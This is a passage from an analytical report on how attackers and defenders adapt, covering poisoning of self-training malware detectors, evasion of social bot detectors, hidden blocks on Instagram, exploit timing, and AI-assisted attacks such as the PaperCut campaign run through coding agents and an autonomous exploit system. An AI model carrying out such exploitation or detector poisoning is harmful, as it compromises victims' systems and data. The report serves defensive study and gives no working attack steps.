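The surest remedy is to retrain on all past data, but this takes a lot of computation because an antivirus company can receive hundreds of thousands of new files a day. Replay takes less, because the company keeps only a small sample of old examples and mixes them into each round of training. Haque and colleagues compared these options by training a neural network on LAMDA one year at a time. They repeated the experiment with 154 malware families, training the network to identify the family of each malicious app. The table gives the average F1 over all the years,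 on a scale of 0 to 100, after the last round of training.

| Data used in each round | Malware or harmless? | Which family? |
|---|---|---|
| New year only | 72.7 | 13.3 |
| New year plus replay of 200 old examples | 80.6 | 12.5 |
| All years so far | 88.5 | 81.8 |

Forgetting did little harm at first on the simpler task. After training on the apps from 2018, all three approaches scored about 76. The network trained only on new data still scored 82.5 after 2024, then dropped ten points in the final round. Almost all the apps from 2025 were harmless, so training on them probably made the network label more apps harmless. Replay reduced the drop, presumably because the stored examples included some malware.

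Replay did not help the network that had to name malware families. A store of 200 examples holds little more than one for each of the 154 families, so this result may be due more to the size of the store than to replay itself. An antivirus company mainly needs to know whether a file is malicious, and even a small store helped with that.

Active learning makes forgetting easier to avoid because it adds so few examples. At 200 labels a month, Chen and colleagues would add fewer than 15,000 labelled apps in six years, so they could keep all of these and the original 30,533. They did not study what would happen if a company had to discard some.

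### When a detector learns from its own mistakes

Some systems, like *ADAPT*, train on the detector's own guesses instead of waiting for labels. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, did this for each new app without human involvement. Its developers reported that it lost only a little accuracy over a long period. Researchers who re-examined it found that it did much worse, and Chen and colleagues report that the detector quickly poisoned itself by training this way.

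Suppose a new malware family produces 100 apps a month and the detector recognises only 30. It adds those 30 to its training data as malware and the other 70 as harmless. Because most of the family's apps are now labelled harmless, the retrained detector may recognise only 20 the next month. Each round makes the error harder to reverse, even though the attackers have done nothing new.

Training only on the detector's confident guesses removes many errors but leaves the confident mistakes, which matter most here. In the Mecor episode, the earlier method misclassified every Mecor app while rating other apps as more uncertain. A detector that trained itself on its more confident guesses could have used some of that ransomware as examples of harmless software.

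The researchers who found DroidEvolver's flaws built a revised version, DroidEvolver++, which they say fixes them. A company could also check a self-trained detector against a small set of expert labels and return to an earlier version if it got worse. That would limit the damage but bring back some of the cost and delay that self-training was meant to remove.

### Training data from attackers

Attackers can also poison a detector. A detector that keeps learning has to train on new files, messages or accounts, and attackers supply some of them. Anyone who can influence this data may be able to change what the detector flags so that later attacks get through.

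Correct labels do not remove this risk. Chen and colleagues warn that attackers could craft malicious apps that experts label correctly but that still gradually shift the detector's boundary between malicious and harmless apps. They did not measure how well such an attack would work against their own method. They note that all active-learning methods in the literature share the risk and call defending against it an open problem.

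This conflicts with the aim of responding quickly. A company that retrains every day has less time to inspect its new data than one that retrains every month, and a harmful batch takes effect sooner. Holding new data back for checks gives the company a chance to notice something suspicious, but adds the length of the check to the adaptation lag for every genuine new attack.

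## Bot detection and slowing what attackers learn

Besides updating its detector, a defender can try to lengthen the attacker's adaptation lag by relying on signals that are hard for the attacker to change or by hiding its own responses. Social networks have tested both approaches on fake accounts, including social bots, automated accounts that pose as people.

### What a bot detector observes

| Evidence | Examples | Cost to the operator of changing it |
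|---|---|---|
| Content | wording, links, hashtags | almost nothing |
| Behaviour | follows per day, time between posts | little, but a slower account also achieves less |
| Connections | age of friends' accounts, groups they join | high, because other people control them |
| Device and network address | many accounts on one phone or address | more equipment or rented addresses |
| Answers to challenges | a code sent by text message, time taken to reply | varies with the challenge |

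Cresci points out in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) that detectors are easier to fool when they use only one kind of evidence. Evading detection can also get easier over time. Facebook's engineers relied on network addresses in 2011, but *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) found that several years later a service selling fake Instagram likes got around a block by sending its traffic through a large network of relay computers.

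### Judging an account by its connections

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector, DEC, that Facebook had been running for more than two years. DEC classifies an account using data on the people, groups, devices and network addresses connected to it. The owner of a fake account controls how many friend requests it sends, but not how many its friends send. DEC summarises data on these connections, for example by averaging the age of the friends' accounts, and then does the same for friends of friends, which gives it more than 20,000 features per account.

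DEC ignores an account's own features, such as whether it has posted a link. An experimental spam model that used this feature flagged almost everyone who posted links, and spammers could easily have changed how they shared them. An account's connections are harder to fake. An operator can connect fake accounts to each other, but an isolated cluster looks suspicious, and linking it to real users brings in data that the operator doesn't control.

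Human reviewers look at hundreds of signals before they label an account, so their labels are scarce. Xu and colleagues therefore trained DEC in two stages. The first used about 32 million accounts that users or other Facebook systems had flagged as fake, hijacked, spamming or scamming, along with 260 million that Facebook had never acted against. These labels were approximate; reviewers checked a sample and found 90–95% correct. A neural network trained on them learned to condense the 20,000 features into 32 numbers. In the second stage, a small set of decision trees learned from those numbers and 240,000 human labels.

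The researchers tested three detectors on 60,000 accounts that had got past Facebook's earlier checks. The table shows how many abusive accounts each caught when 95% of its alarms were correct.

| Detector | Abusive accounts caught |
|---|---|
| Account's own behaviour, human labels | never reached 95% correct |
| Connections, approximate labels only | 22% |
| Connections, both kinds of label | 50% |

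Half of the test accounts were abusive, a much higher share than on Facebook. If one account in twenty were abusive, half of the best detector's alarms would be false at the same setting. In real use, at least 97% of DEC's alarms were correct, so Facebook presumably chose a stricter setting and accepted that DEC would catch fewer abusive accounts.

To measure DEC's effect, reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen users every day for a month. On average, 3.8% of accounts were abusive. Adding back the accounts that DEC had caught raised the figure to 5.2%, so the researchers estimate that DEC reduced abusive accounts by 27%. That estimate may be too high, because other systems might eventually have caught some of the same accounts.

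Attackers had sometimes adapted to Facebook's earlier detectors within hours, but Xu and colleagues say Facebook had no reports of this happening with DEC after its launch. They also saw no meaningful decline in DEC's performance during the month they studied. But a month is too short to rule out slower adaptation. Facebook also retrained DEC regularly, which could have hidden some adaptation.

DEC also has delays of its own. It checks accounts less often the longer they have been active, which saves computing but could delay detection when someone hijacks an old account. The researchers saw little benefit in updating the model continuously because human labels took so long to collect.

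### Bots unlike those in the training data

Cresci describes three waves of social bots. Until about 2011, most had sparse profiles, few connections and obvious signs of automation. The second wave had detailed profiles and often followed one another. The third, from 2016, used stolen names and photographs, had many real followers and mixed a few malicious messages with many harmless ones. A detector built for the second wave worked well at first but failed on the third.

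In research that Cresci summarises, platforms had removed 60% of older bots but only 5% of newer ones. Older bots may have had more time to get caught, which would exaggerate the difference. Hundreds of experienced social media users recognised 91% of the older bots but only 24% of the newer ones. When people miss newer bots, it is also a problem for detectors, many of which learn from labels that people provide.

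As with the decline of malware detectors, the five years or so between waves don't show how quickly individual operators responded.

A detector can also miss bots that are no newer than its training data if they belong to a type it wasn't trained on. Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) tested this in *LOBO* with more than 1.5 million Twitter bots of about twenty types. A detector trained on a mixture of all the types was about 98% accurate. They then trained detectors with one type left out and tested them on that type, using 500 accounts of each. On average, these detectors caught 57.5% of the unfamiliar bots.

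The paper compares this with 94.3% for detectors trained on every type. That figure hardly varies between types, so it may be the overall accuracy on bots and people together. For a clearer comparison, a separate experiment gradually added examples of the missing type to the training data and measured the share of the remaining bots that the detector caught.

| Bot type | No examples | 8 examples | 32 examples | 256 examples |
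|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of an Italian politician | 1% | 72% | 95% | 98% |
| Job-offer spam | 4% | 85% | 97% | 100% |
| Links to scam sites | 2% | 11% | 49% | 82% |
| Bots that contacted decoy accounts | 80% | 80% | 81% | 84% |
| Average of 13 types | 58% | 75% | 83% | 92% |

For the first two types, a few dozen labeled examples took the detector from missing nearly all the bots to catching nearly all of them. The defender's lag would then depend mostly on how long it took to find those examples, and a detector that misses 99% of a new type won't find many by itself. The scam accounts needed far more examples, and the bots that had contacted the decoy accounts hardly became easier to catch. In the researchers' plots, these bots looked much like real users.

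Later work has not removed the problem. *Social Bots* reported in 2023 that the widely used detector Botometer was also less accurate on unfamiliar accounts, and that labelling examples of every new type was extremely expensive. *BotSSCL* (2024) presents a detector that scored an F1 of about 0.67 on bots from a dataset it was not trained on.

Many researchers have switched from judging accounts one at a time to looking for groups that act together. A bot that looks human by itself may still post at the same moments as hundreds of others. Cresci warns that looking for groups can miss small, loosely coordinated ones and mistake well-organised people, such as campaign volunteers, for bots.

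Bots run by language models make both approaches harder. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports that these bots noticeably reduce the performance of leading detectors. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026), detectors that analyse connections had F1 scores of 0.60–0.70 on simulated accounts of this kind, compared with 0.85–0.95 on older datasets. Systems like DEC may have the same weakness, but real operators would still have to persuade real people to connect with their bots, and a simulation can make that too easy.

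### Testing challenges for suspected accounts

When a network suspects that an account is fake, it can ask the user to pass a challenge instead of removing the account. A common challenge is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Challenges give real users a way back in after a false alarm. On a network with billions of users, even a detector whose alarms were 99% correct would wrongly flag hundreds of thousands of people a day, according to Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues in *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems*.

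Their 2020 paper explains how Facebook tests changes to its challenges, but it doesn't report what share of fake accounts passes them. A simple pass rate can mislead because it counts real users and fake accounts together. Suppose an old challenge lets through 200 real users and 100 fake accounts, and a new one lets through 200 and 150. All 50 extra passes are fake accounts, but the rise in the total from 300 to 350 could be mistaken for an improvement for real users.

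Facebook randomly gives suspected accounts either the old challenge or the new one. It then watches how the accounts that pass behave and sorts them into abusive, real, and too inactive to judge. Human reviewers would need to label about 400 accounts per group to estimate the share of each type to within five percentage points. Kozlov and colleagues therefore built a model that imitates the reviewers, using signals such as an account's number of friends and the time it spends on the news feed.

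The researchers did not retrain the first version, and it was out of date within three months. In March 2018, 76% of the accounts it classed as real were real, but by June only 25% were. Attackers were probably not trying to evade this model, because Facebook never used it to block anyone. The researchers think it declined because one important signal had become more or less common among fake accounts for reasons unrelated to evasion. For a later version, which they retrained every day, the same measure fell only from 71% to 61% over six months.

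Between July 2018 and May 2019, Facebook used these models in more than 120 experiments. Reviewers supplied 20,000 labels, and the researchers estimate that the models saved them from supplying another 50,000, a reduction of about 70%.

Xu and colleagues explain that a new defence can do well in a small trial but worse after launch, because attackers have little reason to change their methods when a test affects only a few of their accounts. Facebook therefore kept a small group of accounts on the old challenge after introducing a new one. By comparing the groups, it found three cases in which attackers had adapted. Kozlov and colleagues do not say how long the attackers took to adapt.

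### Hiding a block

Hiding a block is meant to lengthen the Defence phase of Facebook's four-phase cycle. DeKoven and colleagues tested this in 2017 on five services that sold Instagram likes and follows. Customers gave the services their passwords. Some services used these accounts to follow strangers who might follow back, while others had the accounts like and follow each other. Three of the services together earned more than $1 million a month.

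The researchers set a daily limit on activity and divided Instagram accounts into ten equal groups. For six weeks, Instagram immediately blocked any follows above the limit in one group. In a second group it let them through and removed them a day later, and it left a third group alone. The researchers also tested blocking likes, but could not remove likes after a delay.

| Instagram's response | Reaction of the services |
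|---|---|
| Blocked follows at once | immediately cut activity to below the limit, then kept testing it |
| Removed follows a day later | none in six weeks |
| Blocked likes at once | one service reacted, after about three weeks |

The immediate reactions were probably automatic, since the researchers found public code for one service that checked for blocks. The service that took three weeks to respond to blocked likes may have had to write such a check first.

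Instagram then applied delayed removal to 90% of the accounts for about a week, and again the services did not react. When Instagram switched to immediate blocking, the services cut back their follows.

Over the following months, Instagram continued to block likes immediately and remove follows after a day. All the services eventually moved their likes to other networks, where the block did not apply. But two related services moved their follows back to a network where Instagram was still removing them, which suggests that they had not noticed the removals.

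DeKoven and colleagues conclude that delayed removal works better in the long run. They also found that an obvious block can do lasting damage. One service could no longer deliver its likes reliably and stopped accepting payments, listing everything it sold as "out of stock".

The delay leaves each fake follow up for a day. If a service adds 100 a day, an account will have about 100 fake followers at any time, compared with 3,000 after a month without removal. That may be acceptable for follows, but a day's delay in stopping a phishing message would do far more harm, since most victims of a typical phishing page arrive within hours. Hiding such messages only from their targets, as Facebook did in 2011, avoids the delay.

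Delayed or hidden responses can also affect genuine users. On networks that ordinary people used, the researchers set the limit so that only the most active 1% of ordinary accounts would exceed it on a given day. They received only a handful of complaints from legitimate users, though someone whose follow disappears a day later may not notice, or may not know that Instagram removed it.

### Choosing a response for each account

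A network can also vary its response from one account to another. Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Response Optimization*, present a system that Meta tested against scraping, the automated copying of users' data. For each suspected account, Predictive Response Optimization (PRO) predicts the effects of every available response and chooses the one with the lowest total harm:

$$\text{total harm} = \text{predicted abuse} + w \times \text{predicted cost to genuine users}$$

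The weight *w* sets how much harm to genuine users counts compared with abuse. For example, if blocking one honest post is as bad as allowing five spam posts, *w* is 5.

| Response | Spam posts expected | Honest posts blocked | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Show a CAPTCHA | 15 | 1 | 20 |
| Disable the account | 0 | 6 | 30 |

PRO would choose the CAPTCHA. If the account almost certainly belonged to a spammer, disabling it would block fewer honest posts on average and might be the best response. PRO also adds some randomness to its predictions so that it sometimes tries responses with uncertain effects and learns which ones work. This randomness may also make the system harder for attackers to figure out.

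In the main 2023 experiments, Meta randomly assigned suspected scrapers to PRO or to its existing rules and compared the groups over two weeks. The scraping figures count requests per account, giving more weight to requests that returned more personal data.

| | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in each group | about 546,000 | about 495,000 |
| Scraping under the existing rules | 16,700 | 3,540 |
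| Scraping under PRO | 6,830 | 3,380 |
| Change in scraping | −59% | −4.5% |
| Change in days active | +1.4% | −0.4%, not statistically significant |

Wilson and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the rules that PRO replaced. Instagram's rules disabled an account if its score was high enough, while Facebook's were more sophisticated. Meta had also spent more time adapting PRO to Instagram than to Facebook. The 59% therefore depends as much on Instagram's old rules as on PRO.

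The researchers report no harm to users, because people were active on about as many days under PRO as before. But they selected accounts that their classifiers had labeled as automated with at least 90% precision, so genuine users were a small minority of the sample. An average across all accounts could hide harm to them.

Other tests show that such harm can occur. Meta noticed that PRO was too harsh on Instagram's mobile website and configured it to penalise lost activity there. Activity there then rose by 68%, and scraping fell by 12%. These figures compare one week with another and don't come from a randomised experiment, but they suggest that the earlier settings had been keeping many people away. In another case, a bug trapped some users in a challenge that asked for photographs of their faces. PRO stopped using the challenge two days after the bug appeared, without an engineer's intervention.

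One experiment also shows roughly how long attackers took to respond. In March and early April 2023, Meta tested a warning that suspected scrapers had to acknowledge before they could continue. It reduced scraping by 15%, and PRO chose it 13% of the time. Meta then used PRO on more accounts. By late April and early May, PRO chose the warning only 4% of the time, because some scrapers resumed almost as soon as they saw it.

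These scrapers apparently got past the warning within about a month. PRO adjusted automatically because Meta retrained it every day on the results of its actions. PRO can be slower to learn how to use a new response. When Meta added one on Facebook that limited accounts to a single login session, PRO's choices fluctuated for about a month before settling, and scraping was higher meanwhile. The new response eventually cut automated requests by 3%.

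### CAPTCHAs and permitted AI agents

CAPTCHAs depend on puzzles that people can solve and programs can't. This advantage was already shrinking in 2017. Kozlov and colleagues cite work from that year in which researchers broke visual CAPTCHAs with neural networks and audio ones with ordinary speech recognition software. AI models can now interpret images and operate a web browser, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the user is human.

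A puzzle that AI can solve may still slow an attacker down or raise its costs. Suppose each solution costs a tenth of a cent. Opening 1,000 fake accounts would cost only $1 more, but a scraper that had to solve a puzzle for each of a million requests would pay $1,000. Genuine users, however, would not put up with a puzzle on every page. Wilson and colleagues' experiments on Instagram included a CAPTCHA as one of nine options, alongside text-message codes, forced logins and doing nothing, but they do not report its effectiveness separately.

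People also use AI agents to browse, shop and send messages for them. A site that blocks all automation would block these agents along with abusive bots. Instagram faced a similar problem with the services that DeKoven and colleagues studied, whose customers had willingly handed over control of their accounts but still used them. Instagram could identify these customers, but blocking their accounts would also have stopped their legitimate activity, so it limited the number of automated actions instead.

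Instagram already had an official route for users to authorise outside software, with limits on how much that software could do. The services avoided those limits by imitating Instagram's phone app. An official route for AI agents could have the same weakness. It helps a site recognise agents that identify themselves, but abusive operators have a reason to pose as ordinary users.

Automation is also an unreliable sign of abuse. Kozlov and colleagues examined an older Facebook model that used strict rules to spot bots among accounts that had passed a challenge. The model's flags were correct 86% of the time, but it found only 6% of the abusive accounts. Some of those it missed were probably bots, and people may have run others by hand.

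A site can instead judge an account or agent by what it does, for example by how much personal data it copies. This takes longer than checking the answer to a puzzle. When Kozlov and colleagues built a version of their model that waited 81% less time before classifying an account, the share of real users it recognised fell from 64% to 36%.

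## How AI changes the attacker's speed

Attackers' speed is easiest to measure when they exploit software flaws, because vendors publish dated warnings and attacked computers keep dated logs. A patch protects customers who install it, but attackers can also study it to find the flaw and then attack customers who haven't. The time this takes them is part of their adaptation lag.

### What time to exploit measures

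Time to exploit is the interval between the disclosure or patching of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack. It is negative when the attack comes first. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the vendor knows about it, and an n-day is one the vendor has already disclosed or patched.

Published averages for the time to exploit a vulnerability differ widely. Analytics Drift's *AI Made Cyberattacks Faster Than Patches. Mandiant's Data Proves It* reports that Mandiant, Google's security company, put the mean at minus seven days, based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. ThreatCluster's news digest *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Exploitation* gives an average of about 8 hours in 2026, down from 53 days in 2024.

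Much of the difference can come from arithmetic. Suppose attackers exploit two flaws 60 and 5 days before their patches, and three others 1, 4 and 25 days after.

| Summary of the same five flaws | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of all five | −7 days |
| Median of all five | 1 day |
| Mean of the three exploited after the patch | 10 days |
| Share exploited before the patch | 40% |

The one flaw that attackers used for 60 days pulls the mean below zero. If the vendor had found and patched that flaw after 10 days, the mean would have been plus 3 days, even though the attackers would have been no slower. A negative mean therefore shows that zero-days are common or go unnoticed for a long time, not how quickly attackers turn a patch into an attack.

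The starting point also affects the measured time to attack, because a vendor's warning, its patch and the flaw's official identifier can come out on different days. The date of the count matters too. By August 2026, researchers have had two years to observe late attacks on a flaw disclosed in 2024, but they can only have seen the quick attacks on a flaw disclosed in July 2026. Recent averages can therefore look shorter even if attackers are no faster.

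None of these averages isolates the effect of AI. Analytics Drift credits AI with the fall to minus seven days, but the mean combines attackers who used AI with attackers who didn't.

### More flaws and more attacks

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) covers disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) gives the main figures. The monthly rates of exploited flaws in the table are calculated from the totals.

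| | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rated high risk | 28 | 75 |

The analysts think most of the growth came from n-days. If the count of exploited flaws includes all the zero-days, attackers used about 2.6 n-days a month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026, so n-days account for roughly four of the seven extra flaws a month. They say it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use language models on patches and public warnings than to look for new flaws.

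The number of exploited flaws could also have grown because attackers had more known flaws to choose from, even if they became no faster. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 had been exploited, while ThreatCluster's total of about 48,000 disclosures in 2025 implies a share of 0.26% for that year. A given flaw therefore does not seem to have become more likely to be exploited, though attackers may still exploit more of the flaws from 2026.

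AI is also changing which flaws become public. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. The analysts attribute this largely to researchers pointing their AI agents at sensitive software. One such agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access products. Within four days of the flaw's disclosure in early 2026, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and within seven days five more groups were doing the same. In this case AI sped up the discovery, which was meant to help defenders, but the evidence does not show whether it also sped up the attacks.

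According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August. That was unusually high. If the 2026 average of 11 a month includes August, the other seven months averaged between nine and ten, only slightly above the 2025 rate. It is too early to call the increase a trend.

### The PaperCut campaign

The most detailed timeline of an AI-assisted attack comes from GreyNoise, a company that runs a worldwide network of sensors to attract and record attacks. GreyNoise tracked a campaign against PaperCut, software that schools, companies and governments use to manage printing. The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, directed AI agents that ran on OpenAI's Codex, a program for operating coding agents, and used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

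| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August 2026 | PaperCut publishes an emergency advisory |
| 31 August, 14:44 | the attacker sets up an empty workspace |
| 31 August, 18:39 | first real victim, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | full control of that victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | main campaign starts: 11 organisations in 26 seconds, 78 in the first hour |
| 1 September, 17:01 | a standard web firewall stops one attempt |
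| 1 September, 23:12 | more than 223 systems compromised so far |
| 2 September, 15:45 | last new victim; at least 440 systems in 395 organisations |

The attacker took just under four hours to get from an empty workspace to a first victim, but already had experience. GreyNoise had seen attacks on other companies' products from the same server since early July, and the attacker already had, from earlier campaigns, a list of countries to avoid.

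This attacker was also not the first to use the flaws. PaperCut received a report of a compromised server at an education customer on the morning of 27 August, Australian time. Its advisory that day already described active attacks, according to *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* (Greig, 2026). The Dutch government's cybersecurity centre also stated that attackers had used the flaws before updates were available (NCSC, 2026). The security company Huntress found evidence of attacks on two of its customers. The intruders there had mostly been exploring the systems, according to *Hackers Are Probing PaperCut Servers, and 47% Still Have No Patch* (Paganini, 2026).

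The time to exploit these flaws therefore depends on which events it is measured between. The first known attack came before the advisory, so the time from advisory to attack is negative. The attacker GreyNoise followed reached a first victim four days after the advisory, or three days after PaperCut assigned the official identifiers on 28 August, a date given in Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026). Measured from when that attacker started work, the time is four hours.

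The last figure comes closest to measuring what AI can speed up, and it is only about 4% of the time between the advisory and the first victim. The attacker spent the rest of those four days on something else or didn't yet know about the flaws. Even an instant exploit would have brought the first attack forward by only four hours. But if the work had taken a week by hand, the campaign would have begun a week later, when more customers might have installed the patch. Nobody timed a similar attacker working without AI, so it is unknown how much time AI saved.

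Defenders were faster at this step. Security researchers, including some at Huntress, used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). They needed the exploits to understand the flaws. Huntress also helped PaperCut replace its first patch, which had not fully fixed the problem.

The attacker collected login details from 280 of the 440 systems but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, about 3% of the total. These takeovers took between 5 and 144 minutes. The attacker could probably have taken over more networks, because GreyNoise saw no immediate follow-up at many of the other victims.

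Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files that the attacker left exposed on a server, including a summary of 291 failed targets sorted by what had gone wrong. The agents kept notes on failures, and the attacker's software could work on 200 targets at once and retry the unsuccessful ones up to 100 times. This work belongs to the Mutate phase of Facebook's four-phase cycle. GreyNoise's timeline includes one bug that the agents found and fixed without help.

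The operation still involved a person. The agents asked for permission to continue about 80 minutes in, and the attacker later interrupted a long scan. The agents also did not follow instructions reliably. About 20 of the compromised systems were in countries on the attacker's list to avoid.

Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI mainly reduced the human effort needed and that the exploit technique was not new. AI probably made this attack faster to develop, though the evidence for its effect on scale is stronger. Attackers could run automated scans long before language models existed, but a person then had to examine hundreds of different failures and decide what to do about each. The agents did much of that work.

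### Attack systems that run without a person

On 8 September 2026, Google's analysts reported that they had not yet seen criminals use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets, but by 16 November they had. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which the analysts found on an exposed server along with data stolen from victims.

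The system watches popular web applications for new patches, uses several language models to work out what each patch fixed, then writes an exploit and launches it. Its files contained comments in Russian, and the victims' data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Otto reports that Google's researchers did not name a group or state.

This design would remove the longest delay in the PaperCut timeline, the four days the attacker waited before starting work, because a system that watches for patches can start as soon as one appears. If the rest took four hours, as it did with PaperCut, attacks could begin on the day of the patch. This extrapolates from two separate cases, and an attack on a different flaw could take much longer. The exposed server is also weaker evidence of how often the system works than of what its operator built, and a comment in the configuration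 file describes the system as a "pilot".

Other groups automate only parts of an intrusion. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes several open-source programs that companies can use to test their own defences and that attackers have adopted. On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about one of them, ARTEX, which attackers had been using since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other fields. In an earlier case, according to CyberInsider, a criminal used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. That operation did not involve a newly patched flaw.

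Google's analysts write that AI attack tools "trade stealth for velocity", because they leave traffic and traces of code that make them easier to catch. A fast attack may have a shorter exposure window than a slow, quiet one if defenders notice it sooner. The analysts expect the tools to become stealthier, so this advantage for defenders may not last.

Many of the exploits that AI produces don't work. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, patched two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most failed, and Google's analysts think AI probably wrote them. Counting published exploits would therefore exaggerate how fast attackers have become. Defenders still have to spend time testing the exploits to find out which ones are dangerous.

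### Spam and phishing

The evidence on AI-written phishing is much weaker than the evidence on software flaws. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that attackers used AI in late 2025 to work more productively when researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. The report is based on what one company's analysts saw attackers do. Higher productivity means less work for each attack, but attackers may use the saved time to send more messages instead of replacing blocked ones sooner.

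The older measurements suggest that writing was rarely what slowed attackers down. Most of the phishing emails that Gmail blocked in 2019, before language models were widely used, were already new variations. The phishers behind the largest campaigns that Oest and colleagues followed had replacement addresses ready, so there was no lag for AI to shorten.

For attackers who do have to rebuild, the gain from AI depends on how much of the lag is spent writing. Suppose a phisher takes 16 hours to return after a block: 8 to notice it, 4 to write new messages and 4 to get new web addresses and accounts. If AI makes the writing instant, the lag falls to 12 hours. If the defender needs 8 hours to respond, the attack then works 40% of the time instead of 33%. If software also detected the block immediately, the lag would fall to 4 hours and the share would rise to 67%. But detecting blocks doesn't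 require a language model, and at least one service that sold Instagram likes and follows had already automated it in 2017.

AI could also help phishers by slowing the defender down. If a model writes a different message for every recipient, a word-based filter like Graham's learns less from each user report and may need more of them. In the original example, if the defender took 12 hours instead of 8 and the attacker's lag stayed at 16, the attack would be working 43% of the time. A filter that relies on web or network addresses would lose less time.

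AI's clearest effect on this kind of abuse is probably scale. Riley describes a platform for influencing public opinion that a commercial contractor was building with help from Google's Gemini models. The design called for more than 100,000 social media accounts run from racks of phones in the cloud, though that was the planned capacity and many of the accounts may never have existed. The operator also still needed phones and accounts, which cost more than text. Detectors have already lost some accuracy in tests on accounts run by language models, but those tests did not measure how quickly operators replaced removed accounts.

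### Malware that uses a model

Malware authors can use AI to write new versions of their malware before release, or they can build malware that queries a model while it runs. Analysts had found the second kind in active use by late 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes it as malware that changes its behaviour during an attack.

PROMPTSPY, a later example, infects Android phones. It sends information about the screen to an AI model and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe, according to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*. Malware with fixed instructions might fail when an app's layout changes, and the malware's author would have to release an update. A model can handle the new layout immediately, so PROMPTSPY may not need an update. However, it depends on an outside service, and the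 provider can cut it off.

PROMPTSPY adapts to the phone it is on, which is different from evading a detector, and nothing in the account shows that it reacts to being caught. The useful measurement of evasion would be how long a new detection rule keeps working against malware that uses AI, compared with malware that does not. The published threat reports count and describe new tools but do not measure this.

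Attackers also commonly produced new files quickly before AI, as with Dorkbot's weekly replacements. AI may let them make such changes with less effort, or make deeper changes, which would affect a detector more.

HotHardware also covers what Google called the first zero-day exploit that attackers developed with AI. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check many sites require after a password, and Google may have discovered it before the attackers could use it widely. The article concludes that AI has "drastically compressed" the time between finding a flaw and attacking it. One exploit can't establish that without a record of when the attackers found the flaw and how long they then worked on it. It does show that AI can help attackers create new attacks as well as copy old ones.

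### Deepfakes and invented identities

A deepfake is an AI-made image, voice or video of a person. Criminals can use one to impersonate a real person or to support a synthetic identity, a nonexistent person made up of invented and stolen details. Riley mentions photos on fake recruiter profiles connected to a suspected North Korean group. Prompts behind another platform, which targeted political opinion in Europe and the Middle East, included instructions to add camera flaws so that generated pictures would pass for snapshots.

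These individual cases from threat reports show that people who need convincing faces now use AI to make them, but not how much money the faces helped anyone steal. Estimates from companies that sell fraud detection need particular care, since a rise in the deepfakes a company catches may come from more fraud, a better detector or more customers. None of these numbers measures adaptation lag, which would require the date a bank changed its identity check and the date criminals started getting past the new one.

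AI probably speeds up part of an attacker's preparation. Someone who once had to find or edit a separate photograph for each fake profile can now generate hundreds, which shortens this step and allows more profiles. Other steps, such as opening accounts, building a credit history and moving the stolen money, can take far longer than making a picture, and generating pictures faster does little to speed them up.

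Synthetic identities can also lengthen the defender's lag, because no real cardholder exists to report the fraud. The bank may learn of it only when a loan goes unpaid, and even then it has to work out whether the borrower was fictitious or ran out of money.

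## How AI changes the defender's speed

Defenders can use language models for work that used to wait for an expert, such as judging a suspicious file, finding a flaw in a program, or writing the code that repairs it. So far, AI has made flaws much quicker to find, but installing the repairs still takes weeks.

### Detection rules written by a language model

Malware authors can disguise a program's code without changing what it does, so a detector that looks at behaviour should stay accurate for longer. *Trident* tests this with sandboxes, isolated computers that run a suspicious file and record its actions, such as deleting files or starting other programs. These records are long and irregular, which makes them awkward for ordinary classifiers, but a language model can read them.

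The researchers first asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to use these records to judge whether each of 1,000 files was malicious. Half of them were. Gemini caught 96.2% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the harmless files. If one file in a hundred were malicious, about nine in ten of its alarms would be false. Gemini flagged one harmless program partly because the program changed the computer's proxy settings, which control how the computer connects to the internet.

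They then had Gemini turn each suspicious behaviour into a testable rule. The rule about proxy settings failed because it matched 158 of 7,006 harmless files. Gemini wrote 13,998 rules from 4,307 malicious files, and 8,648 of those rules passed the checks, including the requirement that they match no harmless files. The researchers grouped rules that describe similar behaviour. A file that matches more than six groups counts as malicious, a file that matches none counts as harmless, and a file that matches one to six is uncertain.

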